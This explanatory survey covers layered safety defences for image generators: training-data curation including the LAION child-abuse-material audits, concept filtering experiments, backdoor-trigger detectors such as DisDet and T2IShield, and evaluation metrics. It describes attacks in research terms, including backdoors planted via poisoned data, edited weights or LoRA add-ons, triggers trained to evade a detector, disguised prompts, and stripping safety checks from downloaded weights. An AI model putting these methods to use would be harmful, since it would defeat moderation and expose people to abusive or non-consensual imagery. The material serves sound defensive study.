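# Layered defences for image generators: dataset curation, trigger detection, fine-tuning and output moderation

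## What are the four defences, and where in an image generator does each act?

An image generator is a model that makes or edits pictures from text, other images, or both. Two of the best known are Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download and run, and the generator inside ChatGPT, which runs only on the provider's computers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Some generated images are harmful, including sexual images of real people who never consented, depictions of child abuse, gore, faked news photographs, and extremist propaganda.

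Developers try to stop unwanted pictures at four points. They remove unwanted images and captions before they train the model (dataset curation). They check each request before the model makes an image (trigger detection). They change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it less able or less likely to draw certain things (fine-tuning). And they check the finished picture and block it if it breaks the rules (output moderation). Together, the defences in one product are its safety stack.

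Which pictures count as harmful depends on whose rules apply. For *Moderator*, a system that edits a model to fit a written policy, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 153 problematic prompts with the guidelines of six social media platforms and the laws of several countries. They identified 24 kinds of content that somebody wants moderated, but the rules differed. Only YouTube explicitly banned weapon-related content, and Facebook's ban on nudity had exceptions for breastfeeding, health and protest. Any figure for how much harmful content a defence catches therefore depends on the rules used to define harm.

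### From caption to picture

A model asked for a lighthouse in a storm can draw one because it has already learned from a very large set of captioned pictures. Dataset curation acts on that set. It has to come before training, because deleting a picture afterwards doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. For Stable Diffusion and many others, the set came from LAION-5B, a public collection of image-text pairs gathered from the web. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the network that generates the image needs these pairs, while the component that turns the model's internal code back into pixels can learn from pictures alone.

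Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe Stable Diffusion as three components. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. A text encoder, usually CLIP, turns the caption into vectors, c. The diffusion network, Φ, sits between them and can remove noise from a latent because it is trained to predict that noise. In training, the developers add random noise n to the latent of a real picture, and the network predicts n from the noisy latent z, the caption vectors c and the step number. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of ‖n − Φ(z, c)‖².

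Generation runs the process from the other end. The text encoder converts the request into c, and the system starts from pure random noise and removes a little at each step, often over 50 steps. At each one it computes two predictions, one with the caption and one with an empty caption (∅), and combines them:

guided prediction = Φ(z, ∅) + α · [Φ(z, c) − Φ(z, ∅)]

With α = 1, this is just the prediction with the caption. Developers set α higher, commonly around 7.5, which exaggerates the caption's effect and so ties the picture more closely to the request. This is called classifier-free guidance, and several defences act on it. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into the picture of the lighthouse.

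*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) lists four families of models in the history of the field. Two matter for current text-to-image products: diffusion and the autoregressive model, which builds a picture as a sequence. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that an autoregressive model gives a probability distribution for the next pixel or image token (a code for a small piece of the picture) based on all those before it. The system samples from that distribution and repeats the process until the picture is complete. OpenAI's first DALL·E, in 2021, worked this way. Later versions used diffusion, but in March 2025 the company returned to the autoregressive approach with a generator built into GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes.

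The change of architecture matters more for editing the weights than for filtering the training set, screening the prompt or screening the result, because only editing the weights requires knowledge of what happens inside the generating network. Kim and Qi point out that many erasure methods fit one particular diffusion network and need redesign even for an updated version of it, so evidence about erasure in Stable Diffusion does not automatically transfer to an autoregressive product.

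### Where the defences sit

The developer curates the dataset, trains the model, fine-tunes it and releases it. Each user request then goes through trigger detection, generation and output moderation. Curation and fine-tuning happen once per model and change its weights. Trigger detection and output moderation run on every request, as separate software around the generator. Trigger detection may score the words of the prompt or the vectors that the text encoder makes from them, and if users can upload a photograph for editing, it has to cover the photograph too. Output moderation scores the finished image. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes the output check that ships with Stable Diffusion, which replaces a flagged picture with a black one.

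*SafeGuider* sorts defences into only two kinds, internal ones that alter the model and external ones that filter its inputs or outputs. The distinction matters in practice because, as *OPSD-Erase* (2026) observes, anyone who has the code and weights can remove the external defences and run the generator without them. Users of a hosted service don't have that access.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a long survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), groups the defences into four families: dataset curation, trigger detection, model fine-tuning and post-generation content moderation. The list is useful, but Yang and colleagues do not apply it consistently. They file prompt checks, including OpenAI's Moderation API, under post-generation moderation, although a rejected prompt never produces an image. They also put SafeGen there, even though it adjusts the attention layers inside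 the generator. They count guidance during sampling as fine-tuning, but it does not change the model's weights.

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) also classes filters that score only the prompt as post-generation filters. Three papers classify Latent Guard, a detector that looks for harmful concepts in the encoded prompt, in three different ways: Yang and colleagues as moderation, Kim and Qi as fine-tuning (its makers did train on top of a text encoder), and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, as prompt analysis. "Moderation" results from different papers may therefore describe quite different things.

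The four defences can mostly be told apart by when they act. Trigger detection covers anything that can stop a request before the image is finished, whether it looks for a hidden backdoor or an openly harmful request. The name is narrower than the category, since most harmful requests contain no trigger in the technical sense. Fine-tuning covers anything that changes the weights after the original training, including SafeGen. Output moderation covers only checks on finished images. NIST, the US standards agency, used much the same order in a 2024 report on synthetic content, with stages for training data, input and output, but none for editing the model.

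Some newer methods still don't fit neatly into one stage. Li and colleagues built a check that runs while the picture is forming. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it compares the network's internal activity with and without the caption, both of which guidance already computes. It makes one decision after step 15, and if the request looks unsafe, the system skips the remaining 35 steps. This is late trigger detection under the timing rule, because no finished image exists yet. Safe Latent Diffusion is harder to classify. It steers the picture away from unwanted content as it forms, without changing any weights or refusing any requests. Its purpose resembles that of concept erasure, which is fine-tuning or editing meant to remove one concept, such as nudity, from what a model can draw. But like a filter, it can be switched off by whoever runs the code.

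### Five ways to a harmful picture

In a plain harmful request, the simplest case, the user openly asks for something the rules forbid. In a disguised request, the user asks for the same picture in words that a filter does not recognise. Wang and colleagues give the mild example of a system that bans one word for bloodshed but allows a synonym. Researchers have also built programs that search for evasive wording automatically.

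A backdoor trigger is a word, character or noise pattern that makes a tampered model produce an output chosen by an attacker, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a single character, such as an emoji, is enough. The attacker may be an outsider who has planted material in the training data, or the developer. Wang and colleagues mention that a developer could hide a trigger and tell selected users about it so that they can bypass moderation at will, but leave that problem outside the scope of their own system.

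Users sometimes get harmful images without intending to. Yang and colleagues report that prompts which look harmless can produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* concentrates on one version of this, in which two or more concepts are innocent separately but harmful together, and tests about 5,800 such combinations on ten models. One user may use a combination innocently while another uses it to disguise a harmful request, so these two sources of harm differ in intent, which no filter can observe directly.

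The last source is a user who alters the model. A user who has downloaded the weights can delete the safety checks or train the model further on pictures they choose, including pictures of one particular person. Once the checks are deleted, nothing examines the prompt, so it can be as explicit as the user likes.

The table shows what each defence could do against each source if it worked well. It does not show how well each defence works in practice.

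| Source of harm | Dataset curation | Trigger detection | Fine-tuning | Output moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disguised request | Partly | Yes, if it scores meaning and not just words | Yes, if the ability itself is gone | Yes |
| Backdoor trigger | Only if the backdoor came in with the data | Yes | Possibly | Only if the resulting picture breaks a rule |
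| Harmless prompt, harmful image | Partly | Hardly, unless the check runs during generation | Yes | Yes |
| User who alters the weights | Partly | No | Partly, until retraining restores the ability | No |

Curation is rated "partly" in almost every row because a model can combine things it learned separately. NIST gives the example of a real adult who appears only fully clothed in the training data. A model that has learned that person's face and also learned nudity may be able to put them together. The backdoor row is uncertain for another reason. Yang and colleagues cite work in which the backdoor is built into the model's architecture and survives retraining from scratch. Neither cleaner data nor fine-tuning offers an obvious remedy for that kind of backdoor.

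Output moderation is the strongest of the four defences for a hosted service, because it can check an image regardless of how the image was produced. It offers no protection when a user runs the model on a home computer, where only dataset curation and fine-tuning can still work because they affect the weights themselves.

### How to count success and failure

Four metrics recur in the research, and an invented example can define them all. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are hostile and 9,800 are allowed. Its prompt check flags 160 hostile requests and 98 allowed ones, 258 in total. Of the 40 hostile requests that get past the check, 10 end in a harmful image. The other 30 produce harmless output, perhaps because the model cannot draw what the user wanted.

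Recall is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 160 of 258, or 62%. Over-refusal means blocking something the rules allow, and its rate here is 98 of 9,800, or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of hostile attempts that end in a harmful image, here 10 of 200, or 5%. It is lower than the 20% of hostile requests that the check missed because the generator does not produce a harmful image for every missed request.

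Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests are hostile, the same check, with 80% recall and a 1% over-refusal rate, catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 100 others, so its precision falls to roughly 7%. At 4 billion images a week, a 1% over-refusal rate would mean about 40 million wrongly blocked requests a week, assuming one request per image and nearly all requests legitimate.

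Most checks produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A stricter threshold raises both recall and over-refusal, so a recall figure is of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Li and colleagues therefore compare all their detectors at a 5% false-positive rate, which allows at most 15 wrong flags on their 300 harmless test prompts. That rate is sensible for comparing methods, but it would be hard to accept in a product with as much traffic as ChatGPT.

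Papers also differ in what they count as a harmful item. Li and colleagues count every unsafe prompt, even if it would not have produced an unsafe image. Wang and colleagues found that many prompts in I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 inappropriate prompts, do not necessarily lead to images that need moderating. A prompt check's recall can therefore include prompts that would never have produced a harmful image, which an image check's recall does not count. For a whole product, a more informative measure is the end-to-end unsafe rate, the share of test prompts that result in a harmful image reaching the user after every layer has acted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports this rate alongside the shares of prompts that ended in a safe image or in a block.

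All of these rates are per attempt, and users can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 15 times has a 54% chance of getting at least one harmful image. To account for repeated attempts, Wang and colleagues gave 32 Stable Diffusion users a moderated model in one experiment and recorded how many of them could obtain a forbidden picture within 15 attempts.

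## What does removing images from the training data prevent?

Removing images from the training data usually makes a harmful picture harder to generate, but not impossible. How much harder depends mostly on what the developer removes. A model trained without any images of people can't draw a person, but if the developer removes only the worst pictures, the model still learns what people, bodies, weapons and blood look like, and can often combine them. The developer first has to find the unwanted pictures among billions, too many to check by hand.

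### How developers find the pictures

Hash matching is the most exact method. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A developer can compute the hash of every image in a dataset and delete any that match, without anyone looking at the images. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is based on how the picture looks and can still match after the image is resized. Neither can find an image that no one has reported yet.

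Nearest-neighbour search partly gets around that. A model such as CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and similar-looking pictures have vectors that are close together, so a searcher can start from a confirmed match and retrieve its neighbours. In one part of a Stanford audit, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Someone with the legal authority to view the candidates then has to determine which are child sexual abuse material.

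A classifier can score a picture even if it resembles nothing on any list. It estimates how likely the picture is to be explicit, say on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer deletes every picture that scores above a cut-off.

Most web datasets also go through a filter that has little to do with safety. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe how it works. CLIP turns the image into a vector u and the caption into a vector v, and the software computes how closely they point the same way:

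similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The filter keeps an image-caption pair only if the similarity between the two exceeds a threshold. LAION, the non-profit behind several public datasets, used 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp, a later benchmark for dataset building, keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. The filter is meant to drop pictures with useless captions, which are common on the web, and it discards most of what the crawl collected. Because it tests only how well the image and caption match, an explicit picture with an accurate caption can pass.

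### What the audits of LAION found

Because LAION publishes its datasets, outsiders can check them. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M and found images and captions of rape and pornography, along with racist slurs and malign stereotypes. LAION nevertheless released the far larger LAION-5B the next year, using the same kind of CLIP filter and adding a score for explicit content. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) also examined the English part of LAION-5B. In their summary of this work, Hong and colleagues report significant rates of hateful and explicit content in both collections.

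Illegal images had a much bigger effect. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used hash matching, nearest-neighbour search and classifiers to search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers did not view any abuse images. They reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). The audit found 3,226 suspected instances (404 Media), and outsiders validated 1,008 of them. The team had examined more than 32 million entries and thought the validated number was probably "a significant undercount" (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

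LAION took both datasets offline. LAION (2023) said that it distributes only links to pictures on the public web, so a takedown can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes matching the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus 3,114 from Thiel. LAION could do this because it had computed hashes for its own images in 2023 to stop attackers from slipping altered pictures into the dataset. The British list of 2.2 million hashes produced 18 matches, the Canadian list of 14 million produced 1,129, and Thiel's much shorter list produced 1,714. LAION deleted the 2,236 distinct links that matched.

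LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But matching against hash lists can find only what these organisations had catalogued by July 2024, so it doesn't show whether the Stanford figure was an undercount.

LAION used its classifier to catch images the lists might miss. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out pictures that score above 0.95 if the caption also contains suspicious keywords, which removes 65 million pairs, or 1.1%. A stricter version leaves out everything above 0.45, which removes 176 million pairs, or 3%. LAION chose 0.95 because the overwhelming majority of the identified images scored above 0.99. But according to LAION's log, 92 samples from Thiel scored below 0.95, and without the hashes the looser version would have kept them. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough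 to guarantee protection, and urged dataset builders to get hash lists from expert organisations.

Removing the images did not change models already trained on the old version of the dataset. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had partnered with Stability AI on Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024. Nobody can remove the copies people had already downloaded.

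### Who drops out of the data

Hong and colleagues looked mainly at what the CLIP filter removes, whereas the LAION audits examined what remained after filtering. They ran the filter on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind DataComp, and compared the 3.84 million pairs it kept with the pairs it removed.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, against 30% for the whole pool, and data from non-Western websites passed less often than data from Western ones. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The filter removed pictures of older women and younger men especially often. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion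 amplification, because the filter removes proportionally more from groups that were already scarce.

The group labels are rough because they come from software and keywords. The filter may also be removing pictures for some other reason than the people in them, such as poor captions on certain websites. The reason hardly matters for the make-up of the dataset, because the pictures are gone either way. The audit did not test whether a generator trained on the filtered data draws these groups worse.

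CommonPool had already been filtered for explicit text and images, but Hong and colleagues' audit still found 211 sexually explicit captions in a sample of about 400,000 pairs. The CLIP filter removed all but 11 of these, or about 95%, although it was not designed to remove explicit material. At the same rate, between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would survive both rounds of filtering across CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs. This estimate counts only English captions from websites already categorised as unsafe, and ignores the images.

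### Why a model can draw what it has never seen

Even if a filter caught every forbidden picture, the model could still combine elements of permitted ones. In training, the model has to predict the noise in millions of different captioned pictures. Learning how "wearing a hat" changes a picture in general works far better than memorising each hat-wearer separately, and the model can then apply what it learned to people it has never seen in a hat. A generator without this ability would be nearly useless, since users mostly ask for pictures that don't exist yet.

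*Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses handwritten digits to show that a model can generate combinations missing from its training data. The training set contained only thin versions of the digits 0 to 4, but both thin and thick versions of 5 to 9. The model could still draw thick versions of 0 to 4. Its architecture encourages such transfer, so the experiment shows that transfer is possible but doesn't measure how readily it happens in ordinary models.

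Removing only CSAM is insufficient because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18, and a model can learn about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, therefore argue that a developer has to remove all images of children, all sexually explicit images, or both.

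OpenAI researchers removed all images of people from the training set of a model called GLIDE, and afterwards could not get it to draw a person. That is good evidence that filtering out a whole concept can stop a model from producing it when prompted, but few customers want a generator that can't draw people. Stable Diffusion 2's developers removed images with high scores for explicit content, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit images. Sexually explicit content is also hard to filter because it is hard to define.

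Children are easier to define. Two non-profits, the child-safety organisation Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues were the first to assess whether excluding these pictures works.

### The experiment with children removed

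Creţu and colleagues begin by defining security for such a model through a game, as is done in cryptography. The attacker first adapts the model or leaves it as it is, then chooses a prompt and some starting noise, and the model makes one image. The attacker wins if the image matches what they wanted under a labelling rule. The rule can cover more than the subject, for instance photographic realism or resemblance to a particular person.

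If r is the chance of winning with one image, the chance of at least one win in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Their measure of difficulty, Q, is the smallest number of tries that brings this to 95%:

Q = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up

Time counts as well. If adapting the model takes t₁, and making and judging one image takes t₂, the model withstands this attacker when

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

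where the developer chooses t_max, perhaps 20 years. In a hosted service that doesn't let users adapt the model, t₁ is zero, so Q has to be very large. With public weights anyone can adapt the model, so adapting it ought to take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. The definition covers one attacker at a time. Nobody can test every prompt, every starting noise and every way of adapting a model, so no experiment of this kind can prove a model safe. It can only show that one isn't.

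Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods for detecting children in images, using pictures that people had labelled by hand. On a sample from CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, the best method that used captions alone found 59% of the pictures with children, and the best that used images alone found 88%. Combining an image-reading model with a long list of keywords found 93.9%, but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The keyword search matched strings of letters anywhere in the caption, so "brat" matched "celebration".

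The same combination caught 87.3% on LAION-Face, a set of web pictures with faces. A better detector existed for that set, but running it on all 34 million pictures would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. After filtering, about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, even though the filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset.

*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, lists as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9% of the relevant images would stop a model from learning the concept. Earlier research suggests that a model needs some critical number of examples before it can combine concepts, so a good enough filter might leave fewer than that number. Researchers can't test this directly, because generating CSAM is a crime for them too.

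Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for sexual content involving a child. They used glasses because these, like sexual content, change how a person looks and can make it less obvious that the person is a child. The team trained image generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture on filtered and unfiltered versions of each of the two datasets. Paid raters then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

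The filter made only a small difference. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needed at most 12 images from the filtered CC3M model and 9 from the LAION-Face model. The more effective of two approaches to choosing prompts cut these numbers to 9 and 7. By the formula above, 12 tries corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per image. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the filter added at most about 10 queries, so the attacker needed only about two without it. Each query takes seconds on a graphics card.

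The filter also made the children look much older. Raters put their average age at 7.6 years for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one. For LAION-Face, the average rose from 7.4 to 15.4. Both filtered averages are still under 18, so the change would not make an abuse image legal.

Further training undid most of this. After a short fine-tuning run on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more queries than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. The average apparent age fell back to 9.9 and 11.3. Creţu and colleagues also trained the models to reproduce a specific child, each time using one of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, but a small group of internal raters judged those pictures and could have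 missed a modest effect.

The filter may just not have been good enough, so the team tested the equivalent of a perfect one. They used Sprigatito, a Pokémon that appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 and was therefore certainly absent from its training data. Prompting alone never produced the character, even with detailed descriptions. After the model was fine-tuned on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. Perfect filtering therefore stopped people who could only type prompts, but not someone who could train the model.

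Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering offers limited protection for models with private weights and none for models with public weights. "None" is slightly stronger than their results support, since the children still looked about three years older after fine-tuning, but it seems right for practical purposes. The exact query counts are less reliable. Glasses are common and probably easier to add to a picture than the content they stand in for, so the real task may take more attempts. It could also take fewer, because the experimental models were small, and commercial ones combine concepts better and are trained on datasets where the same filter would miss many more pictures of children. The fine-tuning result depends much less on these experimental choices.

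### What else the model loses

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the playgrounds, toys and parents in them. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models 50 times each for a playground, a mother and a woman. Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate for the LAION-Face model but not for the CC3M model, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so many empty playgrounds remain. Mothers became easier to generate but looked older. With LAION-Face, women and mothers appeared more often in paintings or other stylised pictures instead of photographs. The team also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

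These changes barely affect the usual quality scores. Creţu and colleagues used a standard metric to compare generated and real pictures across four datasets, and found a significant change in only two cases. An average over thousands of prompts can hide quite a large change in the pictures for one prompt.

A more precise detector only partly helped. When the team retrained with filters that wrongly removed far fewer pictures, the mothers drawn by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, and its women were no longer significantly more stylised. But the CC3M model now drew fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Some of the damage must therefore come from removing pictures of children, not from removing other pictures by mistake. A larger dataset would probably restore the ability to draw playgrounds, but the skew in who appears would remain as long as the filter removes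 some kinds of mothers more than others.

### Retraining on cleaner data

Most developers filter out other harmful images as well as CSAM, and two studies from 2026 trained generators from scratch to test the effect. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images. They started from 7.94 million synthetic pictures, of which the classifier LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% as violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise unsafe. They then tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial.

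| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but most of the unsafe output remained even when all of that data was removed. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, regardless of its training data. On the adversarial prompts, filtering the original data reduced the unsafe share by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. Friedrich and colleagues report a reduction of about 35%, but they measure it from the 5% dataset, to which they had added extra copies of unsafe images.

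The proportion of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a training set of 7.94 million images and 26.2% in a set of one million. A filter that removes a given fraction of unsafe images should therefore work about as well on a huge dataset as on a smaller one.

Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed seem to account for little of the 16.6%. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four separate classifiers all classified as safe, the figure fell only to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million real web pictures instead of synthetic ones raised it to 23.1%. They conclude that the model was mostly composing unsafe pictures from safe parts. Switching to a text encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the original 16.6% to 9.6%, so the way a model represents the prompt also matters.

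Nudity and sexual content in the output rose closely with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. This fits the composition explanation, because a model needs nudity in its training data to draw it well, but a humiliating scene may consist entirely of ordinary people and objects.

Rajan and colleagues got a much stronger result by removing whole concepts. They chose 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and children, and removed every picture from the dataset CC12M in which an AI model detected one. When explicitly asked for a forbidden concept, a model trained on the full dataset drew it 29.06% of the time, compared with 0.11% for a model trained on the filtered set. The 0.11% figure is not directly comparable with the 13.6% floor, because Rajan and colleagues checked whether a particular thing appeared when a prompt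 asked for it, while Friedrich and colleagues counted any image that a broad safety classifier flagged, mostly in response to adversarial prompts.

The studies also disagree about whether filtering lowers image quality. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss. In the CC12M experiment, the score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, fell from 84.21 to 79.30, even though the test left out prompts about the forbidden concepts. The results probably differ because Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of the images, while the CC12M experiment removed about 38%. A picture of a gun also teaches a model about metal, shadows and hands, so removing many such pictures can make the model worse at drawing permitted subjects.

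Removing only the words doesn't solve this. In a smaller experiment, Rajan and colleagues kept the forbidden pictures but removed the names of the forbidden things from the captions. The model then drew those things 3% of the time when a prompt named them, but 30% of the time when a prompt described them without naming them. A model trained with full captions drew them from such descriptions 40% of the time.

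The paper's alternative keeps the images. During training, a detachable part of the network handles the forbidden concept while a shared part learns the rest of the scene. The developer discards the detachable part before release. On CC12M, this model drew forbidden concepts 1.63% of the time and scored 82.31 on DPG-Bench, recovering over half of the lost quality, though it failed slightly more often. Two published methods for generating hostile prompts succeeded 2% to 4% of the time on a smaller version, compared with 23% to 33% on an ordinary model.

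Later training can weaken all of these results, even unintentionally. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe, and its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It stayed safer than the models trained on dirtier data, but the gap narrowed. They suspect that fine-tuning made the model better at generating images in general, including harmful ones. Developers routinely fine-tune models like this before release, so a safety test done before fine-tuning can overestimate the safety of the released version.

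## Can a harmful prompt or a hidden trigger be caught before an image is made?

Harmful prompts and hidden triggers can often be caught before an image is made. Detectors catch most of the backdoor triggers researchers have tried on them, and one prompt classifier caught 98% of harmful prompts in its developers' own test. But detection gets much harder when an attacker designs the input to evade a particular check, and some harm appears only in the image itself.

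Every company that offers an image generator receives harmful prompts, but hidden triggers mainly threaten people who download a model, or an add-on for one, from a stranger.

### How a trigger gets into a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor in almost any part of a generator. They can poison the training data with captioned pictures that link a trigger to their target. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods. Rickrolling changes the text encoder so that a look-alike letter from another alphabet makes it treat the prompt as a different one. EvilEdit directly edits the weights that connect words to areas of the picture. MasqLoRA hides the backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts a model to a style or subject.

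Tens of millions of people share or download models on open platforms, according to *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Testing a downloaded model on ordinary prompts won't reveal a backdoor.

### Triggers in the starting noise

Some early attacks put the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts, not in the prompt. The values in clean noise follow a bell curve. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) examines attacks in which the attacker blends a fixed picture, such as Hello Kitty, into the noise, which shifts the distribution of values.

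DisDet measures that shift. It sorts the values of the incoming noise into 50 bins and calculates the share in each bin, p₁ to p₅₀. Clean noise gives the reference shares, q₁ to q₅₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Two samples of clean noise differ slightly, so DisDet sets its threshold at the average D for clean noise plus three standard deviations. More than 99.8% of clean noise samples fall below this threshold.

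On models that generate 32 × 32 pixel images, clean noise scored 0.031 on average with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts the threshold at 0.067, three standard deviations above the mean. Noise containing either of two known triggers scored 0.183 or 0.269, depending on the trigger. DisDet detected all the noise containing triggers, both on these models and on models that generate small images of faces.

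Sui and colleagues then trained a trigger to evade their own detector, DisDet. On the first set of models, the trigger scored 0.025, lower than clean noise, and across both sets it passed 99.8% to 99.9% of the time. With the detector in place, the attacks still succeeded in 80% to 99.9% of attempts. DisDet measures how common each value is but ignores where in the noise it occurs, so a pattern with the right mix of values can pass.

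DisDet can only check individual noise inputs. It can't identify the trigger, as *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. *TERD* (2024) describes a way to test the whole model, in which the defender reconstructs a possible trigger from the model and uses KL divergence to measure how far it departs from normal noise.

We can learn little about text-to-image products from DisDet's success or failure, because attacks on these products usually put the trigger in the prompt. The starting noise, which DisDet checks, is then ordinary, so DisDet can't detect the attack.

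### Triggers in the prompt

T2IShield examines how the generator uses each word. The generator's cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, map how strongly each area of the picture responds to each token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" should be brightest where the dog is. A trigger has to override the rest of the prompt, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the other tokens' maps start to resemble the trigger's map.

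The simpler of their two tests averages each token's map over all 50 denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. A low F means the maps look alike, and the test flags any prompt that scores below 2.5. The second test uses the covariance of the maps, which describes in more detail how they vary together, and a classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

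Both tests were evaluated on new triggers from two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The covariance test caught about 86% of the Rickrolling prompts with 97% precision, and 95% of the VillanDiffusion prompts with 80% precision. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.9%, compared with 86.5% for the simpler test. Half the test prompts contained triggers, so precision would be far lower in real traffic, where triggers are presumably rare.

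Either test adds at most 0.25% to the generation time. But both need the maps from all 50 steps, so generation is nearly complete before the check can begin. T2IShield can stop a user from seeing the picture, but it saves almost none of the computation needed to make it.

T2IShield uses binary search to find the trigger in a flagged prompt. Suppose the prompt has 16 tokens and the trigger is token 11. The software makes a picture from tokens 1–8 alone and uses CLIP to compare it with the original picture. The two don't match, so it tries tokens 9–16, which produce a match. It splits that half and gets a match from tokens 9–12. It splits again, and tokens 9–10 fail but tokens 11–12 match. The last split shows that token 11 matches by itself. The search takes four halvings, as it would for any single-token trigger in a 16-token prompt, and six extra pictures. The number of extra pictures ranges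 from four to eight, depending on the trigger's position.

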